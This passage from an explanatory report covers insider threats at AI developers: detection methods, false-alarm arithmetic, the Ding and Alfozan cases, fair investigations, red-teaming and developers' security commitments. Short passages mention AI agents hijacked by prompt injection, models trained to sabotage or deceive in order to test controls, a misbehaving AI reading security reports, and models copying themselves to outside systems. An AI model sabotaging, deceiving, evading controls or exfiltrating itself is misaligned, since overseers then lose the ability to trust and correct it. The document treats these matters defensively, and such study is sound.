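Other tools, known as data loss prevention software, monitor what leaves the network. They compare outgoing files with known confidential ones and flag transfers with unusual sizes or destinations. They can catch an employee who emails a design document home, but they often miss one who retypes it, photographs the screen or sends a little each week.

Physical sweeps look for devices that never connect to the network. Searchers use receivers that pick up radio signals, and handheld detectors that react to hidden electronics even when the power is off. Neither is much help against a recorder that is plugged into the back of a television and stores sound instead of transmitting it. The receiver has no signal to pick up, and the detector reacts to the television's own electronics. It may work better to photograph the back of every screen in a sensitive room and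 check each screen against its photo once a week.

Colleagues can notice things that no sensor measures, such as an engineer who keeps turning up outside a room where he has no meetings, but their reports may be mistaken or spiteful. Tips from outsiders, such as the police, a customer or a journalist, are rarer but can be very specific. Google investigated Ding thoroughly only after it learned that he had given a talk in Beijing.

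### How a team combines them

Large companies often give this work to a small insider-risk team with members from the security, personnel and legal departments, because different departments hold different information. Personnel staff know who has resigned, network staff know who is downloading a lot, and building security staff know whose badge opened which door. If an employee's badge was just used at a California office while their laptop is connecting from Beijing, only someone who can see both records will notice the conflict.

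Investigators can work in two stages. First, an analyst looks for an ordinary explanation without telling anyone, and perhaps without seeing the employee's name. If a thousand downloads coincide with the employee's team moving to a new server, the inquiry ends. In the second stage, investigators open a formal case, which gives them the right to read messages or examine a laptop. A lawyer and someone from outside the security department should have to approve opening the case, and the investigators should record their reason for doing so.

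Investigators are insiders too, and they have more access to other people's secrets than almost anyone. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him. A company should log what its investigators look up, and alert someone outside the team if an employee searches the case system for information about themselves.

### Why most alarms are false

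When insiders are rare, even a test far better than the polygraph produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are insiders, and a test flags 90% of insiders and 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 4.5 insiders and about 50 innocent employees, so only about one in 12 of the people flagged would be an insider.

A second signal can change this greatly. In the table, the second signal is a test as good as the first, except in the last row, where it is a colleague's report. Colleagues are assumed to report 30% of insiders and 3% of innocent staff. All of these rates are invented.

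| The team opens a case when | Insiders flagged, out of 5 | Innocent staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags someone | 4.5 | 50 | About 1 in 12 |
| Either test flags someone | 4.95 | 99 | About 1 in 21 |
| Both tests do, and they are independent | 4.05 | 0.5 | About 9 in 10 |
| Both tests do, but the second also flags 20% of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 10 | About 3 in 10 |
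| The first test does, and a colleague has independently reported the person | 1.35 | 1.5 | About 1 in 2 |

The second and third rows use the same two tests. If the team opens a case when either test flags someone, it catches nearly every insider but doubles the number of innocent suspects. If it waits until both do, it wrongly suspects almost nobody but misses about one insider in five.

The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third. Two programs that both react to late-night downloads will flag the same engineer the week before a release, so the second alarm adds little evidence. Signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different kinds of evidence, such as a network log and a door record.

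A colleague's report is much weaker evidence than the second test, but it still raises the chance from one in 12 to about one in two. The report is independent only if the colleague made it before hearing of the alarm, because if an investigator asks a team whether they have noticed anything odd about a named person, somebody will usually remember something.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the test runs. If the 1% applies to each working day instead of the whole year, the company gets about 50 false alarms a day, or 12,500 a year. To keep the total at 50 a year, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 25,000 employee workdays. A supplier that quotes an error rate should say whether it is per person, per day or per event.

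### How detection software performs in studies

The best published results look similar to the 90% and 1% in the example. In 2020, Duc Le, Nur Zincir-Heywood and Malcolm Heywood of Dalhousie University reported that their machine-learning system detected up to 85% of malicious insiders and wrongly flagged 0.78% of normal cases. If that 0.78% applied to people, the system would flag about four insiders and 39 innocent employees at the company with 5,000 staff, so about one flag in ten would be right.

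That study used an artificial dataset from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, as much of the research does. Real records of insider theft are scarce, and companies don't want to publish their employees' emails. CERT's researchers therefore simulated a company whose staff log in, send messages, browse the web and plug in USB drives. They added insiders who follow scripts. In one script, an employee who never used to work late begins logging in after hours, copies files to a USB drive, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves.

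With artificial data, researchers know exactly who the insiders are, but a program can score well by learning patterns written into the simulation. Real employees also change jobs, fall ill and work strange hours before a deadline. If simulated employees behave more regularly, unusual behaviour is easier to spot. The proportion of insiders can also be unrealistic. One widely used version of the data has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, or 7%, compared with 0.1% in the example above. Another has five among 4,000, which is more realistic but gives researchers only five insiders on whom to test a method.

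The simulated insiders also don't adapt to the detection software. A real thief who knows that the company monitors USB drives can find another way to copy files. A high score on this data is therefore evidence that a program can detect the kinds of theft the dataset's designers had in mind, but very little evidence that it can detect other kinds.

In 2013 Ted Senator and colleagues described a test that came closer to working conditions. The system, funded by the US military research agency DARPA, analysed about 5.5 million actions a day by some 5,500 employees of a real company. A separate group invented malicious behaviour and inserted it into the records. The system's best accuracy index was 0.979, compared with 0.90 on the same scale for the polygraph in the National Research Council's example.

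The system ranked each employee's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked. In the best result, malicious activity was 65 times as common among the 50 most suspicious entries as in the data overall, which would save investigators a great deal of searching. But if only one entry in 10,000 were malicious overall, the rate among those 50 would be only about one in 150. The malicious behaviour was still invented, though at least by people who had not designed the system.

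Companies could learn more by running their own tests. They can ask a trusted employee to copy harmless files marked for the test, using a method the monitoring team doesn't know about, and see whether anyone notices and how long it takes. This would measure the whole process, including whether an analyst reads the alarm.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems it uses to train large AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to much of what he took. The table is based on the March 2024 indictment, the dates in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the account of his companies in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

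| Date | What happened | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account | Nothing, apparently |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, was discussing a post as chief technology officer with him | He did not disclose it |
| Late 2022 | He travelled to China, visited Rongshu and began joining investor meetings | He did not disclose his role |
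| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ended | Nothing, apparently |
| 2023 | He founded his own company in China, Zhisuan | He did not disclose it |
| 24 November 2023 | He presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing | Nothing yet |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploaded more files while in China | Google detected this upload |
| 8 December 2023 | He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files | Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads |
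| 26 December 2023 | He resigned | Google did not yet know about the conference |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learned of the conference, cut off his access and searched his network history | It found the earlier uploads |
| January 2024 | The FBI searched his home and later his personal accounts | Agents found the files |

Google took about 19 months to discover the first upload. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A tool that looked for copies of Google's own documents would not have found any. Uploading to Google's cloud service may have helped him too, since a Google engineer connecting to it doesn't look unusual.

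He also uploaded the files slowly. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, but even the higher count averages only about three a day over the 346 days of the main series. A daily upload limit would probably not have caught this unless he sent the files in large batches, but a running total for the year might have. A review of the 90 days before he resigned would have missed the main uploads, which had stopped nearly eight months before his resignation.

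The December interview with Ding was the best opportunity that Google missed. Google had caught him uploading confidential files, but it accepted his explanation and a signed statement. Its network records already held evidence of his earlier uploads, but Google apparently didn't search them until three weeks later. In the meantime, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Checking the rest of an employee's records after finding one suspicious upload does no harm to someone who has made an honest mistake.

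While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office so that he would seem to be at work. The indictment dates the scans to 4, 6 and 8 December, and Ding spoke to the investigator on the 8th. Google discovered the scans from security video after it had started to investigate. The badge records supported Ding's story until someone compared them with the video.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets about the design of Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that links thousands of chips together, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). On 20 August a federal judge threw out half of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

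The judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside all seven espionage counts. In such cases, US law requires prosecutors to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have found this beyond a reasonable doubt for the period when Ding copied the files. Ding circulated a document in November 2023 that proposed replicating Google's computing platform and adapting it to China's needs, and he later applied to a Chinese government talent programme. But both came after the main uploads, so they were weak evidence of what he intended in 2022.

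Ding's seven trade-secret convictions stand, although MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, and the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him in October.

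Prosecutors could reconstruct which files left Google and when, but they could not prove that the employee took them for the Chinese government. A company is even less able to prove that, but it doesn't need to, because the uploads alone were reason enough to cut off his access.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Alfozan is still open, and most of the evidence is untested in court. OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days.

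Security video showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. OpenAI examined the device, identified him as the person it thought responsible and referred the matter to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty.

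| Subject | What prosecutors allege | What Alfozan or his lawyers say |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder | He hid it in the conference room | He is not guilty of unlawful interception |
| Recordings | 540 on one of his devices, including dozens from OpenAI, some with AI-written transcripts | Most or all of the government's concerns will prove illusory |
| Electronics at his home | Parts resembling the hidden recorder | Devices in his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box |
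| Saudi contacts | Frequent messages with people linked to the government, including a royal who tried to recruit him | He has no special or covert ties to the government and gave investigators access to his phone |
| Travel | A one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October | He had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November and was due to start parental leave |

*OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) and *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (The Straits Times) report the defence's explanations of the electronics and the travel. The lawyers also said that his wife had to leave because her permission to stay was running out, and that she already had permission to return. These explanations are plausible, but they concern whether he planned to flee and don't explain the recordings.

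Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. Prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September, but the complaint dates the planting of the recorder to about the 28th. If both are right, he must have made many of the recordings some other way, perhaps with other hidden devices or by recording meetings he attended. Whether he attended matters legally, because federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, although California law usually requires everyone's consent. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) also dates video of him planting a device to 5 October, several days after staff had found the recorder. The video may show a later visit to the room.

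Whether the case involves spying is even less certain. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the arrest to national security from the start. In October prosecutors wrote that more serious charges might follow, and that Alfozan might have wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both. A month later they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

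On 23 November prosecutors filed a stronger account of what he had recorded. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes recordings sorted by date and renamed by subject, some of them apparently uploaded to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors said many of the conversations "may be" trade secrets. They also said he was often in touch with people linked to the Saudi government during the same period, but did not say he had sent anyone a recording.

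At a bond hearing the next day, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release. In October Tse had kept him in custody as a flight risk, partly because the Saudi consulate offered to pay any bond the court set. This time Tse ruled that a case limited to interception did not justify keeping him in jail. He added that the case before him was not, at that point, about spying, as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan had to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California.

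Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. His lawyer replied that he was obeying every condition and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). None of these reports mentions a new charge. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

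OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If that is right, software protecting those files had nothing to detect. Staff found the recorder after only about two days, which is quick compared with Google's 19 months. But the September recordings, if they are what prosecutors say, went unnoticed for weeks. Limiting door access to invited people, with an alert when anyone else tried their badge, might have drawn attention to his visits earlier.

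### A fair response

Once the team opens a formal case, it should first preserve the evidence. The company has to keep logs that it would normally delete after 90 days, as well as security video, which many systems overwrite within weeks. An investigator should make an exact copy of a laptop's storage, record the copy's cryptographic fingerprint, work only on the copy, and note everyone who handles the original. Otherwise a defence lawyer can argue that someone altered the files, and an innocent employee may lose the evidence that would clear them.

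The company then has to limit what the person could still take. Cutting off every account at once alerts a guilty employee, who may then destroy evidence, and shows everyone else whom the company suspects. If the risk is moderate, the company can withdraw access to the most sensitive files as part of a wider review of permissions, or require a second approval for large transfers. It shouldn't leave someone able to copy model weights just to see what they do. If a theft may be under way, the company should stop it even if that ruins the investigation.

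The team needs to involve lawyers before it reads private messages or searches a personal phone. Lawyers can also keep investigators from breaking the law. For example, a California company that secretly recorded a suspect's conversations could be committing a crime.

The police have powers that a company lacks, such as searching a home or compelling another company to hand over an account. A developer that suspects foreign involvement should therefore call the FBI early. The developer then loses some control, because the FBI may want to watch the suspect for longer than the developer thinks safe, or may make an arrest public. The developer and the FBI should agree on which parts of the suspect's access have to end immediately.

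Before the company decides anything permanent, it should tell the employee what it suspects and give them a chance to answer. The interviewer can ask what the files were for, who knew about the transfer and what records would confirm the explanation. Someone then has to check the answers. Ding's interview failed because Google didn't do this, and an honest employee would benefit from the check just as much as the company. The person who decides on dismissal should not be the one who investigated.

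When the suspect is an AI agent, investigators should save its instructions, the messages it received and a record of every action before they shut it down. They can then run the same model on the same inputs as many times as necessary, which is impossible with a person. If the agent repeats the suspicious action only when a particular email is present, the email was probably a prompt injection, and investigators should look for those responsible outside the company. Results can vary from run to run, however, so a few runs without the suspicious action prove little.

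### Brian Kelley, the wrong suspect

An investigation can go badly wrong by settling on the wrong person. In the late 1990s, the FBI knew that someone had been giving American secrets to Moscow. It concluded that the spy was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who worked on catching foreign spies, when it was actually Hanssen.

Agents who searched Kelley's home found a map of his jogging route through a park, marked with times, and mistook it for a plan of places to leave secret packages. The FBI sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer him an escape. Kelley reported the visit to his employer and also passed a polygraph, but investigators decided that he must be an exceptionally skilled spy.

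The FBI confronted Kelley, a CIA officer, in August 1999, and the CIA put him on leave for well over a year. Agents told members of his family, including his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, that he was a spy. During that time Hanssen, a senior FBI official, resumed contact with Russian intelligence and passed it more secrets. The FBI identified Hanssen only after paying a Russian source about $7 million for a file that included a recording of the spy's voice, which the agents who played it had expected to be Kelley's. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later apologised to Kelley, who went back to work.

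A 2003 review by the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for concentrating on the CIA and continuing to pursue one suspect, Kelley, when the evidence didn't support it. The investigation harmed Kelley and his family and left Hanssen free for more than a year longer.

The investigators' reasoning also invalidates the calculation for the second signal, because a test helps only if guilty and innocent people tend to get different results. If reporting a suspicious stranger made Kelley look guilty, and failing to report him would have done so too, the FBI learned nothing by sending the stranger. An investigator can avoid this by writing down beforehand which result would count in the suspect's favour. It also helps to ask a colleague who hasn't worked on the case to argue that the person is innocent and to name someone else who could have done it.

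When an inquiry clears someone, the company should say so in writing, restore their access and inform everyone who was told about the suspicion. It should also keep the false alarm out of their personnel file. Otherwise, if another alarm is raised later, an analyst may mistake the old one for independent evidence.

### Whistleblowers during an inquiry

An employee who gathers documents to report wrongdoing can look like a thief in an access log. Both may open files outside their normal work, copy them late at night and then contact an outsider. The law protects some of these disclosures, but it doesn't let employees take whatever they like. The team should therefore ask a lawyer whether the law may protect the disclosure before treating the copying as theft. It should not read the employee's messages to a regulator or to their own lawyer.

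Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell a leaker from an employee raising security concerns. The company accused him of leaking. He says he had shared a document of safety ideas with outside researchers for comment, and that it contained nothing sensitive. He had earlier sent directors a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and he believes this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI says his concerns were not the reason. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the company he had complained about also judged his conduct.

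A developer can reduce that conflict by having someone the criticised managers don't control, such as an independent director or an outside law firm, approve any investigation of an employee who has recently raised a concern. The approver should compare when the complaint was made with when the suspicion first arose, and check whether the company has investigated other people for the same conduct. If dozens of staff share draft documents with outside researchers and the company investigates only the one who criticised it, the sharing is probably not the real reason.

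An inquiry can also expose the colleague who reported the suspect. The team should keep that person's name out of the case file where it can, and avoid asking the suspect about anything that only one colleague could have reported. A colleague who reports in good faith deserves this protection even if the report turns out to be wrong, as most reports will.

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on the risk of catastrophic harm, and to give those who use it monthly updates on any investigation. The law also forbids retaliation against them. It covers only employees in those roles, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on more general laws or the company's own promises.

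## Judging how exposed a developer is

An exposure assessment estimates how much an insider could do before anyone started looking. Boards, regulators and government customers may need one even when nobody is under suspicion, whereas an investigation is a search for a particular insider. A single rating can't cover a whole company, because a developer that guards its model weights closely may keep its plans in a shared folder.

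### Tracing the paths to one asset

An assessor starts by naming one asset and one attacker. For example, they might ask whether a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer could copy the newest model's weights. The answer may be different if the asset is next year's release plans or the attacker is a criminal group.

The assessor then lists everyone and everything that can reach the asset, working outwards from the machines that hold it. Starting from an organisation chart would miss backups, software accounts and the cloud provider's technicians. Retired models are also easy to forget, though their weights may still be worth stealing.

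Suppose a company's policy names ten custodians, any two of whom can release the weights. The assessor also finds three administrators who can edit the list of custodians, a team that writes the server software, and an AI agent that installs models and takes instructions from any of 40 other engineers. The assessor then works out how far each of these people could get alone and with one accomplice.

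| Insider | Alone | With one accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Can request a copy, but needs a second custodian | Can copy the weights |
| Administrator of the approval software | Can add a false custodian and copy the weights | Can also hide the change |
| Engineer who instructs the AI agent | Can tell the agent to copy the weights | Can also hide the instruction |
| Engineer who writes server software | Can write code that leaks the weights, but a colleague has to approve it | Can release the code |

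The administrators and the agent are the urgent problems. If each person has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, as in the earlier example of joint approval, the chance that at least two of the ten custodians are compromised is 0.43%. The chance that at least one of the 43 people who can bypass the custodians is compromised is 35%, and requiring a third custodian's signature would not reduce it. The company should instead require two people to edit the list and stop the agent from copying weights without a custodian's approval.

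The assessor also has to find out whether the controls work. A written policy shows only what the company intended. The approval software's settings are better evidence because they show who can approve what today, and trying to bypass the controls provides better evidence still. LiteLLM had a two-person rule, but one attacker satisfied it by using stolen accounts.

An assessment should end with a statement specific enough to be proved wrong. It might read: "It takes two custodians to copy the weights. The monitoring team noticed four of the six copies made to test it, and nobody has tested the cloud provider's technicians." The assessment should also name who accepts the remaining risk and list the changes that would make it out of date, such as a more capable model or a new supplier.

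### What a red team can show

A red team is a group that a company asks to attack it. To test what an insider could do, the team should start with an ordinary employee's account and badge instead of breaking in from outside. It can then stage test thefts like those described earlier, using a harmless file as large as the weights, first with one volunteer acting alone and later with a second volunteer who approves the first one's request.

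In 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned security measures that included simulated insider attacks, physical break-in tests and fake model weights as bait (Anthropic, 2026). The fake weights also help detect suspicious access between exercises, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

A few successful tests are weaker evidence of good monitoring than they seem. If a red team stages five thefts, a monitoring team that catches only 55% of thefts still has about a 5% chance of catching all five. To be equally confident that the monitoring team catches more than 86%, the developer would need it to catch 20 staged thefts in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of theft that the red team tried.

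Which systems a developer tests matters as much as how many tests it runs. Cathedral, a security company in Anthropic's programme for outside testers, attacked the personnel, customer-management and IT software that Anthropic buys from other firms. In less than 12 hours its AI agent reached meeting notes, staff pay, job offers and messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article that relays other reports. Anthropic said the test reached a limited set of systems and no weights or code. If the account is right, the test still exposed the company's plans, as well as pay records that would help a recruiter find staff who might welcome a better offer.

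No red team can measure whether a real employee would take a bribe. A company could hire someone to befriend a researcher and offer money, but a refusal wouldn't show how the researcher would respond to a better offer or a threat, and an acceptance would be a disloyal act that the company had arranged itself. The FBI's fake approach to Brian Kelley, a CIA officer wrongly suspected of spying, harmed him and taught investigators nothing.

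Testers also need permission from everyone who owns what they attack. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try to enter courthouses. Deputies arrested them at a county courthouse, and the sheriff argued that the state had no authority to approve a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. A developer that rents space in a data centre could cause the same confusion unless the landlord and the cloud provider agree to the test in writing. A developer also can't authorise testers to search an employee's personal phone.

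Some lawful tests still do more harm than good. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded, then learned they had failed a security test. GoDaddy apologised. An AI developer should rule out fake romances and any test that exploits someone's debts, family or immigration status. It should tell staff that it runs security tests and not punish people for failing one.

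Developers can test AI agents far more aggressively. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend training models to sabotage or deceive, then checking whether the developer's full set of controls catches them. Anthropic already does this. But a model that researchers have trained to misbehave may be clumsier than one that has learned to misbehave without anyone noticing.

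An assessor should also check what a red-team result measures. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red team had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Those tests measured attempts to get past its biological-weapons filters, so they don't measure its exposure to insiders.

### Insider evidence for regulators

Outsiders can rarely run such tests, so they depend on what a developer reports. Delaney and colleagues want developers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model inside the company is acceptably safe. They organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of how much each kind of evidence can show.

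| Factor | Evidence about insiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Whether internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks more than public ones do; whether they refuse harmful requests from staff | Covers misuse of a model better than theft |
| Motive | Vetting for high-risk jobs; security violations; how the company handles worrying behaviour; the number of people flagged | A low number may mean few insiders or poor detection |
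| Opportunity | The number of people at each level of access; logging; joint approval; training and confidential reporting channels; penetration tests; past breaches | Goes out of date as systems and staff change |

The access counts are probably the most useful item, because an assessor can check them against the company's systems. They would cover everyone who can read the weights, retrain a model, or use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters. The penetration tests should simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

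A company that never looked for compromised employees would flag nobody, so Delaney and colleagues are too generous in treating a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if vetting is thorough. A regulator that rewarded low numbers would also encourage companies to flag fewer people. It would learn more from the number of cases investigated and how they ended.

The proposal would sensibly require a developer to give the strongest case against its own conclusion, explain any missing evidence, and admit what it doesn't know. The developer would have to report every quarter, and within 14 days if a change or serious incident undermines its previous argument. But the proposal covers only harm done through internal models, which excludes a hidden recorder in a conference room or a researcher who memorised a training method.

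Most of the evidence about insider risk would go to regulators in a confidential annex. Publishing who gets access, how the company vets them and what its monitors look for would help an insider avoid those controls. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might also read a public report.

Developers have good reason to keep the details of their controls secret, but the public then can't check the argument that those controls work, and regulators may lack the expertise to do it for them. A government office that holds several developers' confidential annexes also becomes a good place to recruit an insider. A developer can still safely publish which attackers its controls are meant to stop, which tests it ran and who reviewed them.

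Insiders may still see details that are withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) promised staff with regular clearance unredacted versions of the company's Risk Reports, its periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk. This lets employees object if the public version misleads people. But a recruited employee could read the unredacted version too, so details that would help a thief should be shared with fewer people.

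### What the developers promise

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what it promised about insiders in its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to its most capable models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it put the standard into effect eight days later. The change may have made the policy a more accurate account of what the company could do.

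The February 2026 rewrite didn't reverse the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and to collect records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

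The industry recommendations are much stronger, and apply once AI can automate the work of large research teams or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, even insiders with "maximal levels of access" should not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the controls should also apply to the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends security against weight theft roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But it doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.1 did promise that, while Anthropic had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay development if necessary to meet them.

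The rewritten policy therefore added a better standard for insiders but made it conditional. The earlier policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that almost no meaningful commitments about model releases remain, because Anthropic promises a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one.

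The schedule is also tight. Anthropic thinks its models could reach the automation threshold as soon as early 2027. It aims to have its central records and AI monitoring in place by 1 January 2027, but its target for broadly strengthening internal security is 1 July. Even then, it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of an unpublished list. It has built prototypes of isolated research environments to measure how much they slow work, but has not published the results.

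OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This sounds broader than Anthropic's promise because it excludes nobody. But it doesn't specify how capable an insider the safeguards must stop, so an assessor can't tell whether it covers one backed by a state. Outsiders can judge a company's exposure more easily when it says which attackers its promise excludes.

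Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help someone make biological weapons, and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Of the two levels, only SL4 covers insiders who work for a state, and only when they are part of the state's routine operations. The framework's coverage of state-backed insiders therefore depends on how capable Google judges the model to be. The framework also describes measures for internal models that might undermine human control.

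None of the three policies contains a clear, unconditional promise to stop an insider recruited by a leading state's intelligence service. Such a promise would probably be false, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

### Legal duties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models used internally. In California, the plan must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside the company. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Developers must follow the plans they publish, so a weaker plan is easier to comply with.

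Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or carry out sabotage. The measures include background checks for people who could reach unreleased model weights, training in recognising insider threats, isolated environments for running models, and checks for tampering in training data. These measures are closer to RAND's security level 3 (SL3) than to its higher levels. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

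Illinois' SB 315 adds audit duties, but how much the audits help in judging insider risk depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its own plan would pass a company that openly leaves state-backed insiders out of that plan. An auditor who asks for the access list, picks ten names and checks why each person needs access could find problems the company has missed.

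Anthropic's voluntary reviews also differ in whether they cover procedure or substance. Under version 3.1 of its policy, outside reviewers check each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. In a separate review of a Risk Report, outside reviewers examine the reasoning and see nearly all the text redacted from the public version. Anthropic has to commission this second review only when the report covers models past the automation threshold and readers couldn't judge the risk from the public version. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review at other times.

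### Estimates and what they are based on

Public estimates of developers' exposure rest on very different kinds of evidence. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced starting on some SL4 measures and others well behind. If she was right, many of them were only beginning to defend against insiders. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to people at these companies, so her view is informed. But she gave no evidence about any one company, the task force exists to promote stronger security, and the estimate is now 18 months old. An assessor could use it as a starting guess until a developer provides its own evidence.

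Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has said he is 90% certain that spies are inside AI developers. He may know things that outsiders don't, but the figure is his own judgment, and nobody can check it without finding the spies. It is also compatible with spies being rare. If the leading developers employ 10,000 people between them, and each is equally likely to be a spy, a 90% chance of at least one spy requires only about a 1 in 4,300 chance per employee. Nearly every accusation against a particular colleague could therefore be wrong even if Coxon is right.

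Anthropic's stock-market filing is firmer evidence of attempts. The company wrote that "we have been" targeted by people seeking jobs under false identities, according to Constantin. This warning describes something that has already happened, while most of the others in the filing concern what could happen. Companies list all sorts of dangers in such documents, and risks fill nearly a third of this one's 335 pages, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anthropic doesn't say in the warning how many people tried, whether any got a job, or whether they wanted secrets or only a salary.

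The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, based only on public evidence, and the best-known cases since then don't clearly change that finding. The breaches that OpenAI and Mistral disclosed in 2026 involved code and credentials, and OpenAI has found no sign that Abdulrahman Alfozan improperly accessed weights. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that an assessor who looks only at weights would miss most of what insiders and intruders have reached.

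Hiring figures indicate how much effort a developer is putting into countering insider threats. Huxiu reports that Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, counted 33 openings related to insider threats at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. These counts don't show how many people were hired, and a former Secret Service agent quoted in the article says both companies are struggling to fill the posts. The increase could mean that a company is becoming safer, that it has discovered a serious problem, or that it is growing.

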